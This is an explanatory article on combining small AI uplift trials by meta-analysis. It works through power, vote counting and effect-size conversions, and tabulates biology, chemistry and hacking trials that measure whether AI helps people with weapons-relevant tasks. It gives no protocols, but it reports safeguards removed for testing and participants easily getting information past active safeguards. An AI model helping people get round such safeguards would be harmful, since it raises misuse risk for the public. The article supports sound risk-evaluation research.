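# Combining Small AI Uplift Trials by Meta-Analysis

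## What an uplift trial measures and why its results might be pooled

An uplift trial compares how well people given access to an AI model and people without it perform the same task. Many trials study ordinary work such as programming or legal research. Others study misuse by having participants plan a hypothetical biological attack or do the kind of laboratory work an attacker would need. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to hacking. AI companies and governments use the results when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

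Most of the misuse trials are small, so their estimates are imprecise. Medical researchers have the same problem with small clinical trials, and they usually address it with meta-analysis, which uses statistical methods to combine the results of independent studies. Whether meta-analysis suits uplift trials depends on what each trial measures and how precisely.

### The parts of a trial

Active Site, a research organisation, ran one of the larger laboratory trials in the summer of 2025. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the team randomly assigned 153 novices to two arms. The AI arm could use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the control arm had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both arms attempted the same basic tasks in a molecular biology laboratory.

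Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI for a hard task probably differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated or know more to begin with. Random assignment spreads these differences about equally across both arms, so a gap in results that is too large for chance to explain can be attributed to AI access.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that the control arm should have internet access because the fair comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative, which for a would-be attacker is a search engine. The trial then measures what AI adds to a search engine, which is less than what it adds to nothing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies and found that some control arms had only basic search, while others had human experts or alternative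 software.

Each trial also needs an endpoint, the outcome it measures. In planning trials, this is often a score that expert graders give to a written plan. In Active Site's trial, the main endpoint was completing a whole laboratory workflow. The paper on that trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports that 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm did so. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of about 0.8. A ratio above 1 would mean that the AI arm did better. Paskov and colleagues point out that "uplift" is a slightly misleading name, since some of these studies find no improvement.

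Uplift trials have two weaknesses that are hard to prevent by design. Participants know whether they have been given an AI model, so their expectations of it may account for some of the measured effect. People in the control arm can also cheat by using one, which tends to shrink the difference between the arms. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably couldn't get the drug. Pooling trials fixes neither problem, because averaging reduces error due to chance but not error that all the trials share.

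### How much one trial can tell

An invented example shows how much chance can affect a result. Suppose 64 people each write a plan, 32 with an AI model and 32 without, and graders score the plans from 0 to 100. Suppose also that AI access truly adds 8 points on average, and that individual scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points.

An effect size measures how much the two arms differ, in a form that can be compared across trials. For graded scores, it is usually the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the arms' averages divided by the spread of scores. Here it is 8 / 20 = 0.4.

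The trial will rarely come out at exactly 8 points, because chance decides which 64 people turn up and who lands in which arm. The standard error is how far the estimate would typically vary if the same trial were repeated with new participants. In this case it is

20 × √(1/32 + 1/32) = 5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) on either side of the estimate. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Even if our trial's estimate exactly matched the true effect of 8 points, its interval would run from about −2 to 18. That range includes zero, so by the usual convention the result would be "not statistically significant".

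Statistical power is the chance that a trial reaches significance when the effect is real. To reach significance, this trial needs an estimate of at least 9.8 points, which happens about 36% of the time if the true effect is 8 and the standard error is 5. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 200 participants. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI access made no difference, and the conventional threshold for significance is 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, calls for a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. Under that rule, the power of the 64-person trial drops to about 11%.

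Real trials are often in this range. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, which include work on education and software as well as misuse, ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 people split evenly, the power to detect the same effect would be about 55%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an account of a pilot, states that the study lacked the power to give statistically significant results. Power is even lower when few participants succeed. Active Site's trial was large for the field, but the percentages for its main endpoint correspond to about four people succeeding in one arm and five in the other.

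This imprecision matters most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that experts using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the comparison group in one trial, just below a preset threshold of 2. Unless the standard error is tiny, a trial with this result cannot establish whether the true ratio is below 2.

Pooling existing trials costs very little compared with running bigger ones, which are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, as METR reports, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Recruiting experts makes a trial harder still to run.

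### Averaging the trials

The simplest meta-analysis is an average of trial results that gives more weight to more precise trials. For example, one trial might estimate the benefit of AI at 4 points with a standard error of 5, and another, four times the size, might estimate it at 10 points with a standard error of 2.5. The unweighted average is 7 points. Each trial's weight is usually one divided by its squared standard error, so the larger trial counts four times as much and the weighted average is 8.8 points. Its standard error is about 2.2, lower than that of either trial.

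What goes into the average is the gap between arms within each trial. People in one trial are never set directly against people in another, so it does no harm if one team happened to recruit more capable participants, provided that both of its arms shared in the luck. (More capable people may of course gain more or less from AI, and then the gap itself changes.)

Pooling five of the invented 64-person trials lowers the standard error from 5 points to about 2.2 and raises the chance of detecting the 8-point effect from 36% to about 95%. This assumes that the true effect is 8 points in all five. If the effect varies from trial to trial, the gain is smaller.

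### Why counting significant results fails

Vote counting is a simpler alternative to meta-analysis that involves counting how many trials found a significant effect and how many didn't. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2019), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, calls vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable".

A vote count of the five invented trials would go against the effect about three times out of four, even though the effect is present in all five. Each trial has a 36% chance of a significant result, so the chance that exactly three are significant is 10 × 0.36³ × 0.64², or 19.1%. The chance is 5.4% for exactly four and 0.6% for all five, which makes the chance that most are significant about 25%.

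More evidence ought to help, but here it makes things worse. A trial with less than 50% power is more likely to vote "no" than "yes", and the more such votes there are, the more reliably "no" wins. Pooling the same trials has the opposite result:

| Number of 64-person trials | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled average is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 25% | 95% |
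| 11 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 21 | 9% | over 99.9% |

Vote-counting reduces each estimate to a yes or a no, which discards its size and precision. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online statistics textbook, gives an example with three studies. Only the largest study is significant, so a vote count would make the evidence look inconsistent, even though all three estimates are close together and one of the nonsignificant studies has a larger effect than the significant one. In Active Site's uplift trial, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded at one individual task, growing cells in culture, against 55.3% of the control arm, with a p-value of 0.059. A vote count would record that result as a "no", the same as a trial in which the two arms tied.

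### How things stand

Reviews of misuse trials have so far described them side by side. A narrative review posted online in mid-2026, whose author called the search comprehensive but non-systematic, found 11 relevant trials in biology. It did not pool them because the author considered the tasks often too dissimilar for an accurate comparison. The number of separate experiments is probably nearer nine, because two trials appear twice in the review's table, under different levels of participant expertise. The table gives most results as an arrow for the direction of the effect, with an asterisk if the effect was statistically significant. Only two of the 11 entries have an asterisk. This layout encourages vote counting, or tallying the significant results, but with trials this small, two in 11 is weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

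Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, also present earlier studies alongside their own without combining them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Six searches of arXiv and the open web on 4 December 2026 found no formal meta-analysis of misuse uplift trials. A company or government could still have done one without publishing it.

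The closest published meta-analysis covers ordinary work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, as of 26 October 2026. They included only peer-reviewed work, which excluded the preprints and technical reports where most misuse trials appear.

### Two conditions for a useful average

An average of the misuse trials can already be calculated, but it is meaningful only if the trials address a common question and the available results are not a biased selection of all the results.

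Trials don't have to be identical to be pooled, and medical researchers routinely pool studies with different patients and doses. But each trial must help answer a common question, such as how much current AI models improve novices' performance on biological tasks compared with using the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial that addresses this question, in which an AI arm and an internet-only arm worked on computer-based tasks for up to 13 hours. Active Site's trial addresses it too. It is less clear whether the two results should be averaged, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

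Other trials don't measure uplift because they compare AI models with each other. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used the company's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a rival AI model. If the two groups performed equally well, it could mean that both models helped a great deal or that neither helped at all.

Mismatches can also be harder to spot. Gupta and colleagues list differences between existing studies in who counts as a non-expert, which threats the study covers, what the control arm has and how graders score the plans. In their own study, they separated AI's effect on writing a plan from scratch from its effect on improving an existing plan. In at least one domain, both effects were statistically significant but pointed in opposite directions. Both could be called "uplift", but averaging them could produce a figure near zero that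 describes neither effect.

Paskov and colleagues give a rough measure of how many results are missing. Of the 16 studies they discussed, nine were published, four were under review, and three were not expected to appear, for proprietary or security reasons. Missing trials make the average less precise, but they don't bias it unless they are missing for reasons related to their results. In the invented 64-person trials, the true effect is 8 points, but the published estimates would average about 13 if researchers released only the significant results and about 5 if they released only the non-significant ones.

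It is hard to predict which way selective publication would bias the average effect in misuse trials. A company might prefer to publish reassuring results and might withhold alarming ones on security grounds, which would lower the average. An academic team might find a striking positive result easier to publish, which would raise it. To be pooled, a trial's published report also needs to include the number of participants and the spread of their scores, because without them nobody can work out how much weight to give the trial.

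## The trials that could be combined

About a dozen public trials have tested whether AI helps people with work relevant to biological or chemical misuse. Three took place in real laboratories. Active Site ran the largest of the three, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes it in full. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a pilot with ten people and published it as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the third, which had eight people.

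The other trials took place at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), of the research organisation RAND, had people plan biological attacks. OpenAI ran a similar study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar hazard. Anthropic ran the rest and reports most of them in system cards, the documents it publishes about its new models, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

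In nearly every trial in the table, the control arm had internet access. The second column gives the status, where known, of the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The years are publication years.

| Trial | AI model and safeguards | Participants (AI arm, control arm) | Endpoint | Result | Obstacle to pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 2026 | Mid-2025 models from three companies; safety classifiers off | 77 and 76 novices | Completing a laboratory workflow | 4 of 77 against 5 of 76; risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Very few successes |
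| Los Alamos, 2025 | OpenAI's o1 | 5 and 5 novices | Completing a three-day laboratory task | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at the first attempt | Experts helped people who got stuck; final control count inconsistent |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot, 2025 | A version of Claude | 8 in total | Basic laboratory tasks | No evidence of uplift | No scores or arm sizes |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Several mid-2025 models; safeguards on | 10 novices who alternated between arms; 47 divided between arms | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Many answers from the same few people |
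| Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024 | Two public models; safeguards on | 36 experts, students and novices, in teams | Graded attack plan | No significant difference | One score per team |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, in a research version with weaker safeguards | 50 experts and 50 students, about 25 per arm in each group | Accuracy and completeness, each out of 10 | Accuracy up 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students); not significant | Several scores from each person |
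| Esvelt, 2025 | Language models available by early 2025 | A small number of trained biologists | Predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar hazard | Slightly worse with AI; not significant | No other trial uses this endpoint |
| Anthropic, weapon acquisition plans, 2025 | Claude 4 models; safeguards removed | Groups of 8 to 10 | Graded plan | Much higher scores with AI | Anthropic's 2025 article shows the scores only in a chart |
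| Anthropic, virology protocols, 2025–2026 | Four Claude models; safeguards removed in at least the last two rounds | 10 and 11 (Opus 4.5); 10 (Opus 4.6) and 12 (Mythos Preview) with 6 controls | Graded written protocol | 1.97 times the control score with Opus 4.5; significantly better than control with Mythos Preview | Two rounds share a control arm, whose score is disputed |
| Anthropic, creative biology, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6; safeguards removed | 20 biologists with PhDs in total | Graded report on a new method | About twice the control score | Only an approximate ratio in the text |
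| Anthropic, chemical plans, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5; safeguards removed | 7 and 3 chemists with PhDs | Graded plan | "Significant uplift" | No scores |

### Trials in the laboratory

Active Site's eight-week trial had 39 sessions of four hours each. Most participants were undergraduates, and few had much experience of biology. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI models before being randomly assigned to an arm. The AI arm could then use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The researchers blocked AI models, email and messaging apps on the control arm's computers so that nobody could get outside help.

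The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells in culture, cloning DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use. The main endpoint was completing the three middle tasks, which only nine of the 153 participants did. With so few successes, the confidence interval for the risk ratio is very wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half.

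The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but its p-value of 0.059 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, which can also detect a worse result, would roughly double the p-value. This matters little for pooling, because an analyst can instead use the counts, which give a risk ratio of 1.25 (95% interval about 0.97 to 1.60).

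Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But people decided whether to keep attending after the random assignment, so if having AI influenced who stayed, the two arms are no longer comparable. A meta-analysis would therefore normally use the figures for all 153 people.

AI seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. But in the cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Four people in the control arm admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

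The Los Alamos pilot gave ten employees with no laboratory experience about three days to make bacteria produce a protein. Three people in the AI arm succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the control arm, a risk ratio of 3. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either arm, chance would still put at least three of them in the AI arm about 26% of the time.

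Participants who failed could try again, and the published figures for final success conflict. According to the text, four of five people in the AI arm and three of five in the control arm eventually succeeded. But the counts by attempt show only two successes in the control arm, one at the first attempt and one at the second. The risk ratio is 1.3 if three people in the control arm succeeded and 2 if two did. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so it is hard to know how either arm would have done without that help.

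Anthropic's pilot, which it ran in 2024, used fairly basic tasks. It found no evidence of uplift, and both arms did surprisingly well.

Easy tasks leave little room for AI to raise the success rate. If 60% of the control arm succeeds, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if everyone using AI succeeds. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because almost everyone failed its main endpoint. The Los Alamos team concluded that such studies should focus on recording in detail how people use AI rather than on significance tests. Pooling would work best if several teams chose tasks of similar difficulty.

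### Biology problems on a computer

The trial by Scale AI and SecureBio found a much larger effect than Active Site's trial did, though both used models from roughly the same period. It had two groups of novices. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet between tasks. Another 47 people, who had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program, did longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to one arm.

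Across all the tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. For four of the eight sets of tasks, the researchers also had results from experts who used only the internet. The novices with AI beat these experts on three of the four. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Safeguards were active, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

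When people alternate between arms, each person serves as their own control, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But ten people produced a large number of answers in this trial, and answers from the same person tend to be alike, so a meta-analysis that treated each answer as a separate participant would give the trial far too much weight.

The researchers added Claude Opus 4 halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it. For one of the longer tasks, they also gave the published paper behind the task to participants but not to the models. They think this probably reduced the advantage of having AI, because the control arm no longer had to find the most important source.

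### Planning studies

RAND's study had 36 people plan biological attacks in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use one of two AI models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Graders scored each team's plan, so the 36 people produced only 12 results.

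OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI judged none of these gains statistically significant. A meta-analysis could include the experts and the students as separate results, since they are different people, but it should not count accuracy and completeness as independent results, because the same people produced both.

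Esvelt's study was smaller. He asked biologists about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The biologists had graduate training but did not know the subject. Those with AI predicted the dangers slightly less well than those without it, apparently because the models misled them with false claims, but the difference was not statistically significant.

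Anthropic's planning trials came later and found clearer effects. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than people with only the internet.

Anthropic contrasts this with a similar experiment from 2023, apparently RAND's, and attributes the change to better models. That may well be right, but RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, while Anthropic had removed the safeguards from Claude. Comparing the two trials cannot separate the effect of better models from that of the missing safeguards.

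### Anthropic's virology trials

Anthropic has repeated one exercise often enough to produce something like a series. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders give each protocol a score, which Anthropic reports as a fraction of the maximum. They also count how many of 18 critical failures it contains, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. These are the results for the people who had AI:

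| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | In a chart only | 4.3 |

The table doesn't reliably show how fast the models improved. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using its predecessor, and Anthropic notes that the different time limits may explain some of the differences. (In the last three rounds, everyone had 16 hours of working time, but spread over different numbers of days.) With only about ten people in each group, chance could easily explain the rest. Comparing each group with a control arm that worked under the same conditions would avoid the problem of time limits.

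The Opus 4.5 round had such a control arm, with 11 people. The AI arm scored 1.97 times as high, so the control arm must have averaged about 0.31. Anthropic lists a single control arm of six people for the next two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A meta-analysis that treated these as separate trials would count those six people twice. To avoid this, the analysis would have to merge the two AI groups or allow for the overlap in some other way. Anthropic also does not mention random assignment between these groups in its description of the trial.

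A control arm of six people gives an imprecise baseline. With 12 people in the AI arm, the standard error is half the standard deviation of individual scores, so the 95% interval extends almost a full standard deviation on either side of the estimate. Adding more people to the AI arm would barely help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to about 0.41 standard deviations.

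Published figures for this control arm's average score also differ. Anthropic reports that people using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control arm, but it shows the control arm's average only in a chart. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27. Another account gives 0.37, and puts the average for people using Mythos Preview at 0.64. If 0.64 is right, the AI arm scored either 2.4 or 1.7 times as high as the control arm, depending on which control figure is correct. The threshold in the Opus 4.5 trial was 2, which lies between those ratios.

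Anthropic also has a threshold for critical failures. In earlier rounds, it would have treated an average below 4.5 in the AI arm as an important signal of growing capability. In February 2026, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considers more representative of the difficulties people have when they carry out a protocol. Two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but above the new one. Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times without human participants and averaged 4.0 critical failures. Those runs measure what the model can do alone, so they do not belong in an average of uplift.

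The creative biology trial used similar participants but a different task. Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists into a group with Claude and a group without it, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological methods. The group with Claude scored about twice as high, although the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

### Control arms became rarer in 2026

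Many of Anthropic's recent exercises have no control arm. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise catastrophic scenarios. In June 2026, Anthropic gave similar work to five teams of three using Mythos 5, and again describes no control arm. It ran one small controlled trial that month, in which seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no p-value, so "significant" may mean large rather than statistically significant.

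Another exercise for Mythos 5 compared specialists in plant disease with general microbiologists, all of whom had the model. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Such exercises test whether AI can make up for missing expertise, which is relevant to risk, but they cannot produce an uplift estimate because no team worked without AI. Seven of the nine participants in September thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinions are much weaker evidence than a control arm would provide.

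### Hacking trials

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes a hacking trial with 62 of the company's employees, half of them experts and half novices. Each person attempted one challenge with only the internet, then a different one with the internet and Meta's Llama 3 model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Because the challenge with AI always came second, practice may have raised scores on it and tiredness may have lowered them. This trial and the newer one by Aguirre and colleagues could both be included in a meta-analysis of hacking trials, but averaging them with biology trials would make little sense.

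### How few of the trials match

These trials would be easiest to pool if they shared an endpoint, a type of participant and a generation of AI model, but hardly any share all three.

Three trials tested novices with models from around mid-2025, but they measured different outcomes. Active Site's trial measured laboratory work, Scale AI and SecureBio's measured accuracy on biology problems, and Anthropic's measured the quality of written weapon acquisition plans. The three laboratory trials, Active Site's and the two pilots, have more similar endpoints, but the pilots used older models and much easier tasks.

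RAND's and OpenAI's studies may be the best-matched trials from different organisations. Both involved planning, included experts and students, and used models from about 2023. They differed in their safeguards and in whether people worked in teams, but an analyst could reasonably combine them. However, the average would describe models that are now badly out of date. Gupta and colleagues' 2026 study is more recent, but an analyst would first have to choose between its two measures of uplift.

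The closest match on all three counts is between the rounds of Anthropic's virology series for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. They used the same task and type of participant, and Anthropic released the three models within about six months. Together, the rounds involved 49 people, fewer than the 64 in the invented trial described earlier, and only 17 of the 49 were in a control arm. A larger pool would have to mix endpoints, so it would need a common scale for laboratory success rates, accuracy on test questions and graded plans.

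## Putting different endpoints on one scale

To pool trials, an analyst needs an effect size and a standard error from each one, all in the same unit. Uplift trials rarely report results this way. Some count successes, some grade written work, and some record how long people took or how many steps they completed. Standard formulas can convert most of these results to a common scale, but the converted results may still measure different abilities.

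### Success or failure

The risk ratio is the easiest measure to interpret when people either succeed or fail. The odds ratio is similar but compares the odds of success in the two arms. Odds are successes divided by failures rather than by everyone. The two ratios are close when success is rare and far apart when it is common. In a training example from Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, 5 of 65 people have a headache, which is a risk of 0.077 and odds of 0.083. When 130 of 165 people are still awake, the risk is 0.79 but the odds are 3.71.

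Confusing an odds ratio with a ratio of accuracies can exaggerate uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but labels the interval around that figure an odds-ratio interval. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate. An analyst should enter the 4.16 as an odds ratio.

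A practical advantage of the odds ratio is that it gives the same effect size whether the analyst counts successes or failures. In Active Site's trial, AI access raised the success rate for growing cells by 25% and cut the failure rate by 30%, so the effect looks larger or smaller depending on which rate the analyst reports. The odds ratio is 1.79 for success and 1/1.79 for failure, which are equivalent.

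Ratios are awkward to average. If AI halves the success rate in one trial and doubles it in another, the two results should cancel out, but the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. The natural logarithms of 0.5 and 2 are −0.69 and 0.69, which average to zero, and converting zero back gives a ratio of 1. Analysts therefore typically work with the logarithm of a ratio (Higgins, Li and Deeks, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*) and convert the answer back at the end.

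### A worked example

In Active Site's trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 people without it completed the laboratory workflow. The calculation has five steps:

1. The risk ratio is (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79.
2. Its logarithm is −0.236.
3. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65.
4. The 95% interval for the logarithm is −0.236 ± 1.96 × 0.65, or −1.51 to 1.04.
5. Converted back to ratios, the interval runs from 0.22 to 2.83.

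The published interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is slightly narrower. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* uses the Koopman method, whose interval contains every ratio reasonably compatible with the counts. The five-step method assumes that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true with nine successes.

Both intervals lead to the same conclusion, but the difference between them can affect pooling. When a trial's counts are unavailable, analysts often estimate its standard error by dividing the interval's width on the logarithmic scale by 3.92 (twice 1.96). Here that gives 0.61 instead of 0.65, which would increase the trial's weight by about 13%. It is better to use the counts where they exist, with the same formula for every trial.

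Almost all of the standard error comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, the terms for the number of successes. If the same nine successes had come from 1,530 people instead of 153, the standard error would have been only slightly smaller, at 0.67.

A control arm with no successes is harder to handle, because the ratio then requires dividing by zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing performance with AI by performance without it as the main measure of harmful uplift, and treats an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people an ability they previously lacked. But chance can easily produce an infinite ratio in a small trial. If 5% of people would succeed with or without AI, a trial with ten people in each arm has a 24% chance of at least one success in the AI arm and none in the control arm.

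When one arm has no successes, analysts often add half a success and half a failure to each arm. This turns 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 into a risk ratio of 7. Adding a tenth instead of a half would make the ratio 31, so the result depends mostly on an arbitrary choice. As Cochrane notes, a trial in which nobody succeeds in either arm provides no information about the risk ratio or odds ratio.

### Graded scores

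The usual measure for graded scores, the standardized mean difference, was 0.4 in the invented 64-person trial. Its standard error is

√(1/32 + 1/32 + 0.4²/(2 × 64)) = 0.25.

The last term is there because the standard deviation is itself an estimate.

In small trials, the standardized mean difference is slightly too large on average. A common correction is to multiply it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of results. This reduces it by about 1% for 64 people but 8% for 12 results, the number of team scores in RAND's study.

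Another option is the ratio of means, which is the AI arm's average score divided by the control arm's. If the control arm in the invented trial averages 40 points and the AI arm 48, the ratio is 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.50. Here are the formulas for all four measures:

| Measure | Formula | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | (a/n₁) / (c/n₂) | √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂), for the logarithm |
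| Odds ratio | (a/b) / (c/d) | √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), for the logarithm |
| Standardized mean difference (SMD) | (m₁ − m₂) / s | √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + SMD²/(2(n₁ + n₂))) |
| Ratio of means | m₁ / m₂ | √(s₁²/(n₁m₁²) + s₂²/(n₂m₂²)), for the logarithm |

The AI arm has *n₁* people, with *a* successes and *b* failures, an average score of *m₁* and a standard deviation of *s₁*. The control arm has *n₂* people, with *c* successes and *d* failures, an average score of *m₂* and a standard deviation of *s₂*. The pooled standard deviation, *s*, combines both arms, measuring each score's distance from its own arm's average.

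An analyst should treat experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success as graded scores, even though they look like success rates. Gupta and colleagues had experts rate the accuracy and completeness of each part of a plan on 11-point scales, and also estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the plan would work. If the average estimate were 10% without AI and 20% with it, the analyst should not report a risk ratio of 2. Nobody has succeeded or failed, so the standard error for success counts doesn't apply.

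### Time and steps completed

Time to success is hard to analyse because many people never succeed. Active Site used the average time to success within the study period, which counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole period. For growing cells, the average was 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 in the control arm. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 16 days, so the six days saved with AI access equal about 0.38 standard deviations.

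Less time is better, so the analyst has to reverse the sign of a time result before combining it with others. The right direction isn't always obvious from a measure's name. Gupta and colleagues list a measure called "evasion likelihood" but define it as the probability that security forces stop the plot, which would make a higher number worse for the attacker.

When almost everyone runs out of time, an average time can look much more precise than it is. In Active Site's trial, 144 of the 153 people never finished the whole workflow, so the two groups' average times were 52.0 and 51.9 days out of a possible 53. The ratio of these averages is 1.00, and the standard error of its logarithm is only 0.014, compared with 0.65 for the risk ratio. An analysis that mixed ratios of times with risk ratios would give the time result more than 2,000 times as much weight as the risk ratio, even though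 both depend on the same nine successes.

For steps completed, Active Site's researchers used an odds ratio that compares how likely people in each arm were to reach a given step or go beyond it. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This method uses information that a pass-or-fail result discards, but it assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step. The published results allow a rough check of that assumption because each task had a milestone partway through. For growing cells, the odds ratio is 1.68 at the milestone and 1.79 at completion, which fits the assumption well. For cloning DNA, it is 1.29 at the milestone and 0.82 at completion. That gap could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, a single odds ratio would hide that AI helped people reach the milestone but not complete the task.

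### From an odds ratio to a standardized mean difference

Pooling success counts with graded scores requires converting between them. The standard method is to multiply the log odds ratio and its standard error by √3/π, or about 0.55.

A pass or fail result shows only whether a person's underlying performance was above some mark. Suppose that performance follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, and that AI access shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. The logarithm of the odds ratio is then the size of the shift, wherever the pass mark is, on a scale where the curve's standard deviation is π/√3. Multiplying by √3/π converts the shift to standard deviations.

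Applied to Active Site's trial, the conversion gives these results. The counts follow from the published percentages and ratios, and positive numbers favour AI:

| Endpoint | AI arm | Control arm | Odds ratio | SMD (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, milestone | 58 of 77 | 49 of 76 | 1.68 | 0.29 (0.20) |
| Growing cells, completed | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.79 | 0.32 (0.19) |
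| Growing cells, average time | 33.3 days | 39.3 days | Not applicable | 0.38 (0.16) |
| Cloning DNA, milestone | 22 of 77 | 18 of 76 | 1.29 | 0.14 (0.20) |
| Cloning DNA, completed | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.82 | −0.11 (0.24) |
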